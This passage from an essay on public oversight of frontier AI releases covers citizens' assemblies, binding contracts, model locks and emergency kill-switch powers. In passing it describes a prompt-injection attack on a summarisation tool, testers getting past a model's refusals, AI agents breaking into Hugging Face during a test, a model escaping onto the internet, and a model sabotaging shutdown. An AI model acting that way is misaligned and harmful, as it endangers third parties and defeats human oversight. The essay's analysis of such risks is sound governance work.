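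Simulated participants with no real person behind them are less useful still. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, simulated participants discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the participants already agreed. Such simulations can help organisers find faults in a process before real people take part, but they are not evidence of what the public wants.

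Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss information that companies cannot share with the public. In the release case, they could read the developer's complete test results without revealing how to attack a hospital. But if a member's agent came back in favour of release, the member could not find out why. This would be the blind deference Lafont objects to. Independent testers who could see the results and answer members' questions would be better.

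### Should AI judge or only assist?

Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models out of formal decisions. People who lose a vote can accept the result because they understand majority rule and can check the count. If a language model combines everyone's views into a decision, the losers cannot inspect how it reached that decision, and the same model might reach a different one if run again. They also object to AI representatives, even accurate ones, because people would lose the chance to change their minds by meeting opponents.

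Their evidence on language models' errors dates from 2024 and earlier, and models have improved greatly since then. The argument about losers does not depend on those errors, because even if a better model produced a wiser compromise, someone who disliked the result would still have to take it on trust.

The experiment with agents partly tests the argument about changing minds. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points after their agents deliberated, and by 15.4 points after they took part themselves. People can evidently change their answers without joining the discussion. But the study had no group that answered twice without deliberation in between, so some of both shifts may be ordinary inconsistency.

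Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, are more hopeful. They argue that AI can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, at little extra cost per participant. They too would keep language models away from formal decisions, citing Lazar and Manuali.

Enríquez and colleagues treat a summary as support for human judgment, whereas Lazar and Manuali point out that every summary selects what to include and, in the extreme case, turns many views into a single decision. Whether a summary supports judgment depends on how it is used. It helps members judge if they can compare it with the original comments and reject it, but if an official reads nothing else before deciding, the model's selection determines much of the decision.

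Much of the public may be less worried than the philosophers. In the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues survey, 58% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions than their local representatives. This may reflect low confidence in representatives as much as confidence in AI. In an OECD survey, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. People can also believe that AI could decide better without agreeing to let it decide, and most participants in the experiment with agents preferred to speak for themselves. In the release assembly, AI should be able to translate, sort and draft, but only members should vote.

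### How a summary can mislead

Even an AI assistant can distort the result, most likely by leaving out dissent. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models summarise common points well but tend to miss rare ones, which may include the best idea or a warning from the few people a policy would seriously harm. If 900 comments support a quick release and 15 hospital technicians explain why they could not repair their systems in time, the summary "most people support release" is accurate but omits the repair problem, which the assembly most needs to know about.

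Common measures of a summary's quality can miss such errors because they count the words the summary shares with the original. For example, a summary that dropped "not" from "The developer should not release the model before hospitals have repaired their systems" would keep 12 of the 13 words but reverse the meaning.

The supplier of the model may also want a particular result. If the developer's own model summarised the evidence on whether to release its successor, nobody could easily tell a deliberate bias from an accidental one. A competitor has the opposite interest. The release assembly should therefore use neither company's model, even if one is free.

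Participants can also attack the tool. They might hide an instruction in a comment, such as an order to describe all objections as minor. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Lazar and Manuali expect more such attempts as the stakes rise.

### How to check a summary

Organisers should publish the instructions they gave the model, its exact version and settings, and the comments with names removed. Outsiders could then repeat the work and see whether the summary changes. It is best to publish after comments close, because attackers could otherwise use the instructions to design their comments. The OECD advises governments to consider models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A supplier also cannot quietly change these models halfway through the process.

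Running several models from different companies is an easy second check. If only one mentions the hospital technicians, an organiser knows to investigate that difference. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text can omit the same things.

People should also read a sample of the original comments, but a simple random sample may miss important dissent. Camden's residents submitted 2,235 priorities in the first phase. If 20 of those submissions had raised the same serious objection, a random sample of 100 would have missed all 20 about 40% of the time. Auditors should therefore take a second sample from the comments that the software found hard to classify, and read every comment from the groups that the decision would hurt most.

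Finally, participants can vote on whether the summary is fair, though a single figure can mislead here too. Suppose 80 members of the release assembly favour release and 20 oppose it. If 76 supporters but only 6 opponents approve the summary, its approval is 82% overall but 30% among opponents, the people it was most likely to misrepresent. Organisers should report each side's approval separately and let the opponents write their own paragraph. Approval cannot replace the audit, because it has the same weakness as members' ratings of a briefing.

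### Persuasion outside the room

None of these checks covers what members hear outside the sessions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An assembly member's vote may be harder to change than a decision to donate, because members have spent days listening to both sides, but a campaign would not have to persuade many of them. If release needs 60 votes and 57 members favour it, three more would change the outcome.

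Researchers could also mistake the effect of such a campaign for the effect of deliberation. A control group would reveal a nationwide advertising campaign, but not one that targeted only the 100 members.

Organisers should keep members' names secret until after the vote, and ask members to report anyone who contacts them about the release. Banning chatbots would be impractical, since many members use them every day, and Camden's experience suggests that few would switch to an official one. It would be better to begin each day by asking what members have read or heard since the last meeting, so that experts from both sides can respond in front of everyone. Facilitators can also take a secret poll at the end of each day and another the next morning. A large overnight shift may only mean that members have had more time to think, but it gives facilitators a reason to ask what changed their minds.

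## Making decisions bind companies and governments

Suppose the release assembly refuses to approve a model because only 57 members vote for release, three short of the 60 required. The developer still has the model, the computers to run it and customers who want it, and its competitor may release something similar within weeks. Whether the refusal holds depends largely on what the developer arranged before the assembly first met.

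### Promising, preparing and giving up the power to refuse

Three of the dimensions that Ovadya and colleagues use determine whether a refusal holds: commitment, integration and ability to bind. Commitment is only a promise to follow the result, though breaking that promise harms a company more if its chief executive made it in public.

Integration means that the company arranges its work so that it can keep the promise. Staff have to deliver the test results to the assembly on time, and engineers have to build a version that only listed security firms can use, in case the assembly restricts the release. Contracts with customers have to allow for a delay, because a developer that has contracted to launch on 1 June will struggle to comply if the assembly calls for a delay on 30 May, even if its promise was sincere.

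A developer can bind itself to a decision if it can give up the legal or technical power to refuse it. For example, it could sign a contract that lets an independent body ask a court to stop a release, or give outsiders part of a digital key that the model needs to run for customers. The developer still needs integration. Even with a strict contract, it may fail to withdraw a model within 24 hours because nobody built the means to do it.

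### Who can undo each instrument

The table compares seven ways to hold a company or government to a decision. The speeds are rough and vary between countries.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How fast | What undoing it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The company alone | A day | Bad publicity and some trust |
| Company charter or trust | Whoever the founding documents name, often directors together with shareholders or trustees | Weeks to months | Votes, legal fees and perhaps a lawsuit |
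| Contract | Both parties by agreement, or one party by breaking it | A day, for a party that breaks it | Damages or a court order |
| Condition of government purchasing | The government, while a company can escape by not selling to it | Days to months | Little for the government, lost sales for the company |
| Regulator's rule | The regulator, the legislature or a court | Months to years | Hearings, published reasons and legal challenges |
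| Statute | The legislature and, in some countries, a court | Months to years | A public vote for which legislators answer at the next election |
| Referendum | Only the voters in some places, parliament in others | Often years | A new campaign, or the anger of voters whose decision parliament ignored |

The instruments that are hardest to undo also tend to take longest to create. With a competitor three months behind, there would be no time to pass a statute or hold a referendum about this one model, though either could set a standing rule for later ones. Referendums also don't always bind legislatures. California's legislature usually cannot change a law passed by voter initiative without voters' approval, but Britain's parliament is legally free to ignore the result of most referendums.

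A contract is the most practical choice for a first assembly. The members go home after the vote, so an independent foundation should sign the contract and have the money to enforce it. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter the developer from breaking the contract. If an early release would earn the developer $500 million and the foundation has an even chance of winning in court, breaking the contract is profitable on average unless the penalty is at least $1 billion. A court order that stops the release is better than damages, because money paid to the foundation doesn't protect hospitals from attack.

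A determined parliamentary majority can eventually undo any of these instruments, since a legislature can usually repeal its own laws. But the instruments can force the majority to act publicly and slowly.

### Locking a model

Technical controls would make a forbidden release difficult as well as unlawful. A developer could encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that only certain computers can decrypt them. It could set up those computers to run the model for the public only after receiving a digital signature, and divide the signing key among five holders, such as a court, a university and a hospital association, so that any three of them together can sign.

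The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret like this in 1979. The secret is the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can find the secret. For every possible secret, there is a parabola that passes through two given holders' points, so two holders together learn nothing about it.

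Requiring more signatures protects better against pressure from the developer, but makes it more likely that an absent holder will block a release the assembly has approved. Suppose each of the five holders has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure. If they act independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. Requiring all five signatures would cut this to 0.001%, but if each holder also had a 10% chance of being absent, at least one would be missing 41% of the time. The figures for pressure don't hold if one donor pays all five holders, because they may all give in together.

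Even a perfect lock can't stop a developer from using any unencrypted copy of the model it kept, or from training another. It also doesn't ensure that the testers' report was honest, and it is useless if the developer has ever published the weights. The developer should always be able to shut the model down without anyone's signature, so that a lost key can't keep a dangerous system running.

A developer can also train rules into the model, as Anthropic did with principles from the public. But further training can weaken those rules, and in the release case, testers have already got past the model's refusals.

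### Promises that nobody could enforce

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own safety rules for increasingly capable models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

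A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones may build the same dangerous models. But a pledge to pause matters most during a race, and the developer in the release case leads by only three months. Anthropic could drop its pledge because nobody else had to agree. Developers still paused some of their work in 2026, so a company may act cautiously without a binding duty, but outsiders cannot rely on it to do so.

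An agreement between competitors might remove their fear of falling behind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's report describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A signatory that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but a hospital harmed as a result would have no claim under it.

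Governments also make promises of this kind. In April 2019, President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The convention's 150 members, chosen by lottery, delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three of them within days, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends, and said he accepted the other 146.

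Many of the 146 proposals were not adopted as written. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. When the convention's members assessed the government's use of their proposals in February 2021, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

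The convention still influenced the law, and parliament had the right to amend a bill. Macron's mistake was to promise more than he controlled. He could issue some regulations himself, but he could not make parliament pass a bill or make its two houses agree. An honest promise would have covered only what he could do himself, such as naming a route and a date for each proposal and publishing the members' wording beside the government's so that everyone could see the difference.

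### What Meta gave up and what it kept

Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, can order the company to restore or remove a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. According to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, this power rests on legal commitments. Facebook also promised in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) to apply a decision to copies of the post where this was technically and operationally feasible. But the Board can only advise on the policies Meta applies to millions of other posts.

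This gap mattered in January 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board had no power to reverse the changes, but CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that it rebuked Meta that April for acting "hastily".

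Meta also pays for the Board and chose its first co-chairs. According to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, the company considered abandoning the Board before agreeing to new funding that should keep the Board running through 2028. Although Meta cannot veto a ruling on a post, it could have stopped paying the Board's members.

The high published figures for how often Meta follows the Oversight Board's advice include recommendations that it has not finished carrying out. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74% of 317 recommendations as implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80% of 326, but this includes recommendations that the company has only agreed to explore. Meta's list of the status of each recommendation is more useful. For the second half of 2025, it marks 21 of 89 as complete,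 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as needing no further updates. Only six of the 43 recommendations on policy were complete. The list may leave out recommendations that Meta finished earlier, so the share completed since the Board began could be higher.

The Community Forums that Meta runs with Stanford can only advise the company. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the views of 1,545 people in four countries guided its notifications about how its AI uses data, its approach to chatbot memory, and its move to a more neutral default manner for AI agents. Meta also says an earlier forum on bullying contributed directly to "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in its virtual worlds.

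These effects may be real, but Meta is the only source for them, and it might have made the same choices anyway. Participants in 2023 overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations if users know about it, a finding that would suit a company that wants personalised products. Stronger evidence would be a profitable feature that Meta dropped because a forum opposed it. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and its page on the 2025 industry-wide forum list findings from the next two forums on AI but name no resulting product changes. Some may still follow, as Meta says its forums often address long-term questions.

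Meta has also tried binding votes. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but the effort failed because of low turnout (Frazier, 2026, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*). The company had agreed to obey the result only if 30% of users voted, which meant roughly 300 million people by the last vote in 2012. About 670,000 took part. Nearly nine in ten opposed the company's plan, which included ending such votes, and the company went ahead. The developer in the release case could make an equally empty promise, for example by agreeing to obey only a unanimous assembly.

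### How a sponsor can capture a process

A sponsor captures a democratic process when it controls enough of it to get the answer it wants without touching the vote. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examine why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each commissioned a deliberative project, what remit each company set and what came of the results. The company can control all three, so they are good places to look for capture.

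The first thing to settle is the question, because its wording can limit the answers participants give. Meta asked its 2024 forum how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences to users". This assumed that personalisation was desirable and left participants to discuss how to do it. They supported personalisation, and might still have done so if Meta had asked whether agents should remember people at all, but the forum's main question did not test this. Similarly, the developer in the release case could ask "What safeguards should accompany the release?" and never be told not to release.

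A developer that sponsors an assembly also controls its timing. If it calls the assembly after it has signed customers and announced a release date, members will feel pressure to approve. It can also hold the assembly in a month without bad news about AI, or not call one for the model it is most worried about.

Finally, the sponsor can choose which results to use. Suppose the assembly sets ten conditions. Seven cost almost nothing, such as publishing a summary of the tests, while three would delay revenue. The developer adopts the seven and announces that it has accepted 70% of the public's conditions, even though the three it rejected may be the ones that protect hospitals.

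Stanford publishes the full results of Meta's forums, so outsiders can at least see what the company ignored. But Meta still chooses the questions, and says it looks for significant, difficult and broad topics. For an assembly on a model's release, an independent body should write the remit after hearing from the developer and its critics, and the model's test results should trigger the assembly.

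Governments that sponsor an assembly can also shape the options its members consider. A ministry whose policy already reflects years of company lobbying may hold an assembly mainly to win support for that policy. Members may sincerely endorse it without knowing who shaped the options.

### Signs that a reader can check

Outsiders can check whether a company replied by a fixed date, gave reasons for each refusal and kept a public record of what it carried out.

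| Sign | Oversight Board's policy advice | Community Forums | Release assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply due by a set date | Within 30 days | No fixed date | Within seven days, and before any release |
| Reasons for each refusal | Meta responds publicly to every recommendation | Meta's pages describe some uses but list no refusals | For each condition the developer vetoes, the new test result that justifies it |
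| Record of what was carried out | A list with the status of each recommendation | Occasional updates on separate pages | A dated entry for each condition, confirmed by someone outside the company |

By these signs, the Board's advice is much easier to track than the forums' results, although neither binds Meta. Meta's *Further asked questions* sets the 30-day limit. For the forums, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that Meta would disclose more about how it acts on results, and that the Lab would hold calls to tell past participants what became of their views. The calls are a good idea because participants know what they said and can object if the company misreports it.

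A company can show all three signs and still refuse everything important, so readers should look for at least one decision that cost the company money or delayed its work. They should also be suspicious when items stay in a category such as "in progress" for years.

### A council that chooses constitutions

*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) argues that voluntary experiments are not enough and that policymakers should create incentives for deliberation. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that runs Meta's forums. Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has proposed one such incentive, which uses the US government's power as a customer.

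Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council would have 100 members, selected at random to represent the country. After a three-month briefing, they would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. Frontier developers, some research organisations, and any member of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidates. Federal agencies would then buy only models trained on one of the three chosen constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse the candidates and test how models trained on them behave. CAISI could also reconvene the Council and suggest amendments if a constitution became inadequate within the two years.

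A developer could follow none of the three and give up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks large firms and other customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. He chose a new body over Congress partly because so many Americans distrust Congress that they would automatically reject its choice of values.

The Council would be open to capture. If three large developers submitted the constitutions they already use, and the Council chose those, nothing would change. Even with a better selection, each developer could pick the least demanding of the three. A company with millions of users could gather 100,000 signatures in an afternoon. CAISI would also have considerable influence because it would screen the candidates and help prepare the briefing, and a president who wanted particular values in AI models could pressure it. Reserving one of the three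 places for a constitution from outside the industry would help, and so would letting rival groups add to the briefing. Because members serve for two years, lobbyists would have much longer to reach them than with a short assembly, so members should also have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

The legal position is uncertain. A government can generally decide what it buys, which makes a purchasing condition easier to defend than a direct order. But the US Constitution specifies how people who exercise significant federal authority must be appointed, and those methods do not include a lottery. An official could formally adopt the Council's choice, but would also be free to reject it, so the choice would no longer bind the government. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2013, in a case about aid organisations, that the government could not use funding to dictate what recipients say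 outside the funded programme. Courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as its developer's speech. Frazier's proposed condition on the models that agencies buy is therefore legally safer than a condition on everything a developer sells.

The proposal's biggest weakness is its limited coverage. It would not reach a developer that sells nothing to the government, and one that does could train other models on other constitutions. Its effect also depends on how much the contracts are worth. If federal sales and the customers who follow them bring a developer $400 million a year, and compliance would cost it $2 billion, it will give up the sales. Above all, a constitution governs how a model should behave, not whether the developer may release it. In the release case, the model's rules already require it to refuse attackers, and the danger comes from people who bypass those rules.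 The government could apply the same method directly to release decisions by buying only from developers that submit dangerous models to an assembly and obey the result.

### The case against binding

Voters cannot remove the members of a citizens' assembly, so if the assembly's decisions are binding, there may be nobody for voters to hold accountable. If attackers use a model the assembly approved to shut down a hospital, the developer can say it only did what the public wanted, and ministers can say they didn't make the decision. If the assembly only advises, whoever makes the final decision remains responsible and can lose their job over it.

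This objection is much stronger when the assembly binds an elected government than when it binds a company. Patients already cannot vote out the developer's chief executive, so moving the decision from her to 100 members of the public takes no power away from voters, as long as their representatives can still step in.

A legislature should therefore keep the power to overturn the assembly's decisions, but only by a recorded vote and with published reasons. The developer would lobby for such a vote, but it would have to persuade a majority of legislators to take responsibility for the release under their own names, which is harder than persuading its own board. The same rule would have suited the French convention, because parliament could have changed the proposals openly and nobody would have told the convention's members that it wouldn't.

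In the release case, the contract should say that a recorded vote of the legislature can end the six-month refusal early.

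## Deciding in time

The release case allows about three months, which is generous. In 2026 OpenAI first warned that its model Astra might be dangerous, then released it 27 days later. Ireland's 2016 citizens' assembly took about three months just to reach its first meeting.

### Two clocks

Ireland's parliament approved that assembly in July 2016. The members reported on abortion in June 2017, and a parliamentary committee replied that December, 17 months after the approval. Voters changed the constitution in May 2018. In France, the climate convention delivered its proposals 14 months after President Macron promised it, and the climate law followed 14 months later. Local assemblies can be quicker, but a national one normally needs a year or more.

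AI companies decide much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then had to decide how to continue its training and whether to release Astra, which took no part in the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents begin their attack, which lasts until 13 July | 0 |
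| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | 10 |
| 7 August | OpenAI says Astra may have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity | 27 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | 48 |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating | 52 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | 54 |
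| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again after a model finds a way onto the internet | 71 |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra | 79 |

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at the Critical level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was released two days after its rating was confirmed, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The earlier warning, reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), is a better starting point for a public decision because it left 27 days.

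The public often learned of a decision too late to influence it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the two-week pause in the past tense. The September pause ended on 1 October, but the company didn't announce this until 23 October, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). OpenAI was also willing to delay a release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The company released a replacement on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

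Models also improve while an assembly meets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks eight times as long by the end of a twelve-month process, but only about 8% longer by the end of a fourteen-day one.

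These figures are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019, which would mean a 17-fold or 3.6-fold increase in a year. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length that the best models have reached. And a model that can handle tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous.

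### Keeping a trained body ready

An organiser can save months by recruiting and training people before there is anything to decide. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* suggests holding deliberations every month or quarter and settling the exact question shortly before each one.

The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community, which has fewer than 80,000 residents, set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses subjects, and separate assemblies of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lottery, discuss them. The Council's members are drawn by lottery from former assembly members. Parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. Subjects have included care work, inclusive schools and housing.

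Since 2021, Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents who serve for a year. In July 2024 the city council adopted a bill on homelessness that the assembly had written.

Both bodies still spend months on a subject, so neither is good evidence that citizens can decide in two weeks. Their experience is more useful for understanding what happens after a vote. The Belgian Council can ask parliament what it did with last year's recommendations, whereas an ordinary assembly has disbanded by then.

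Training a reserve of 300 people for 20 hours each would take 6,000 hours before they decided anything, as much as the whole fictional British assembly. They would also need practice; Chwalisz and colleagues compare the ability to deliberate to a muscle that weakens when unused. As with Frazier's council, lobbyists would have longer to reach the members, and the more the members learned about AI, the less they would resemble the public. Replacing a third of the reserve every six months would limit both problems but require more training.

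### Starting automatically

Starting the assembly automatically at L4 saves the weeks people might otherwise spend arguing about whether to hold one. Companies already use such triggers internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

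The wording of the trigger strongly affects how much time an assembly has. If it had to wait until OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, it would have had two days, compared with 27 if the trigger covered preliminary evidence. But an early trigger would also produce false alarms. If only one warning in three proved correct, the reserve would meet three times for every real case.

The trigger should also depend on what a model can do, whether or not the developer plans to release it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. A model kept inside the laboratory would not set off a trigger tied to release, though it could still escape or give its owner great power. The trigger also needs to be in a law or contract,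 because a developer can rewrite its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to do so just as its models were reaching the highest thresholds.

### Setting conditions that expire

A slower assembly could decide once what evidence developers must provide, and leave inspectors to apply those requirements to each model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes something similar for training. Developers should, it argues, have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually meet the standard of a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

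General conditions save time but can miss new dangers. Suppose an assembly had required models to refuse at least 90% of attempts to get past their safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% in the company's own tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would have passed. But Astra is also much better at attacking computers, so each attempt that succeeds could do more harm. Conditions also give considerable power to the inspectors, who decide whether a developer has met them.

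Old conditions should therefore expire unless someone renews them. But participants then have to examine the subject again, and a company that dislikes a rule can wait for it to lapse. Renewal can also become a habit. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept the emergency over Iran in force since 1979. Someone other than the person who holds a power should decide whether to renew it.

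Both permissions and restrictions should expire. If task lengths double every four months, a six-month-old approval rests on evidence from when the best models could handle tasks only about a third as long. Attackers may also have developed better tools since the approval for getting past the model's refusals, even if the model has not changed.

### A decision in fourteen days

The timetable below combines these remedies for the release case. Members have already had 20 hours of training, so 40 more give them the same 60 hours as before.

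| Day | What happens | Hours for each member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reports that a model may have crossed the threshold, and a hold on its release begins | 0 |
| 1 | Organisers draw 100 members from the reserve of 300 in public | 0 |
| 2–4 | Independent testers examine the model while members revise the basics online | 4 |
| 5 | The developer, testers, hospitals and security firms present their evidence | 5 |
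| 6–9 | Members question the witnesses in small groups and together | 16 |
| 10–12 | Members draft conditions, and engineers check whether each is workable | 12 |
| 13 | Members read the final text at home | 0 |
| 14 | Members vote, with 60 votes needed for release, and publish their reasons | 3 |

If OpenAI had reported Astra on 7 August under these rules, the panel would have voted on 21 August, 13 days before the actual release, so the public decision need not have delayed the model.

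Astra also shows where the timetable is weakest. OpenAI took 25 days to get from a first suspicion to a confirmed rating, so outside testers could not have finished by day 5, and the panel would have had to decide on preliminary evidence. The panel should be able to extend the hold once, by up to 30 days, if it names the missing test. If the developer hands over its evidence late, the hold should grow by the same number of days, because otherwise the developer would gain by delaying.

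Day 0 can also slip, because a developer that postpones a test also postpones the report. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. CPO Magazine describes an Illinois bill that allows 72 hours for critical safety failures, while a federal bill would allow 15 days. With a 15-day limit, the panel could have voted before the developer had to report.

The draw also depends on how many of the 300 people in the reserve can come at a day's notice. If 240 can, organisers can choose whom to seat, but if only 120 can, they will have to seat almost everyone who is free, and the panel will probably lack carers and shift workers. A legal right to time off work, like the one many countries give jurors, would help employees but not the self-employed.

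One panel may also not be enough. Within 75 days, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, held back version 6.1 and released version 6.2. If each version had needed its own panel, OpenAI alone would have used up the whole reserve. Panels should meet for new dangers, and inspectors should handle small updates under the existing conditions.

Finally, a hold on release does not stop a model from causing harm while it is still inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had not released. Stopping this kind of harm requires someone who can act within minutes.

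### Acting first in an emergency

The company can act fastest because it runs the computers. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. But the company may not want to give that order, so a public body also needs the power to give it.

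The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, would give this power to the secretary of homeland security. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the secretary could act if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first limit access or switch off one ability. A company that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day.

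The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to outsiders, but the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the whole idea. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve cyber intrusions immediately, and expects misuse or unforeseen problems instead. He is probably right that officials would be slower than the company's own engineers. But the power is most useful when a company refuses to act, and in that case a slow order is better than none. The danger of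 misuse is a good reason for strict time limits. Without them, a government could shut down a model because it criticised the president, or because a competitor had better political connections.

The French government can declare a state of emergency alone for only 12 days, after which parliament has to approve an extension. Despite this limit, the emergency declared after the terrorist attacks of November 2015 lasted until November 2017, because parliament extended it six times. Elected politicians are reluctant to end an emergency because voters will blame them if another attack follows.

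Members of a citizens' panel don't face that risk to their careers, so they are well placed to review an emergency order. An agency could restrict a model for 72 hours on its own authority, and a judge could extend this to 14 days. Meanwhile, a panel from the reserve would hear the evidence. The restriction would end on day 14 unless the panel renewed it, and the legislature could overrule the panel by a recorded vote. The agency should publish its reasons on the first day. It might have to withhold some evidence that attackers could use, but it should publish that too once the flaw is repaired.

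A wrongful shutdown also does harm, for instance to a hospital that relies on the model to repair its systems. The panel should therefore be able to end the restriction early and recommend compensation.

### Does haste destroy deliberation?

Chwalisz and colleagues warn that efficiency can remove the "productive friction" that makes deliberation valuable. Their main concern is AI that does participants' thinking for them, but an organiser in a hurry could do similar damage by cutting discussion. The fourteen-day timetable avoids the worst of this because it mostly removes waiting, and members still get 60 hours, including their training.

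But some of the waiting is useful. Between the meetings of a slow assembly, members talk to their families, journalists investigate witnesses' claims, and people outside make up their own minds. Lafont's objection to handing decisions to small groups is stronger when everyone else hears both the question and the answer within two weeks. Organisers also need time to find their own mistakes. The Irish assembly found out about its dishonest recruiter only after his seven acquaintances had voted, and a fourteen-day panel would probably have disbanded before anyone checked.

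A fast panel therefore suits decisions that others can correct, such as a hold, a release to a short list of security firms, or the review of an emergency order. It should not approve the publication of a model's weights, because publication is irreversible. A slower assembly should make that decision and set the general conditions for release, and the hold should last until the assembly has finished.

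## Finding out what AI developers are doing and checking compliance

The fourteen-day timetable for the release assembly begins when the developer reports that its model may have crossed the threshold, so the assembly won't meet if the developer doesn't report. Members may then vote to let only listed security firms use the model, but only the developer can see who is using it. A public body that relies on companies' own reports can't enforce its rules against a company that doesn't disclose its violations.

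### What a public body needs to know

| Information | Why it matters in the release case | Who holds it | Who else may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
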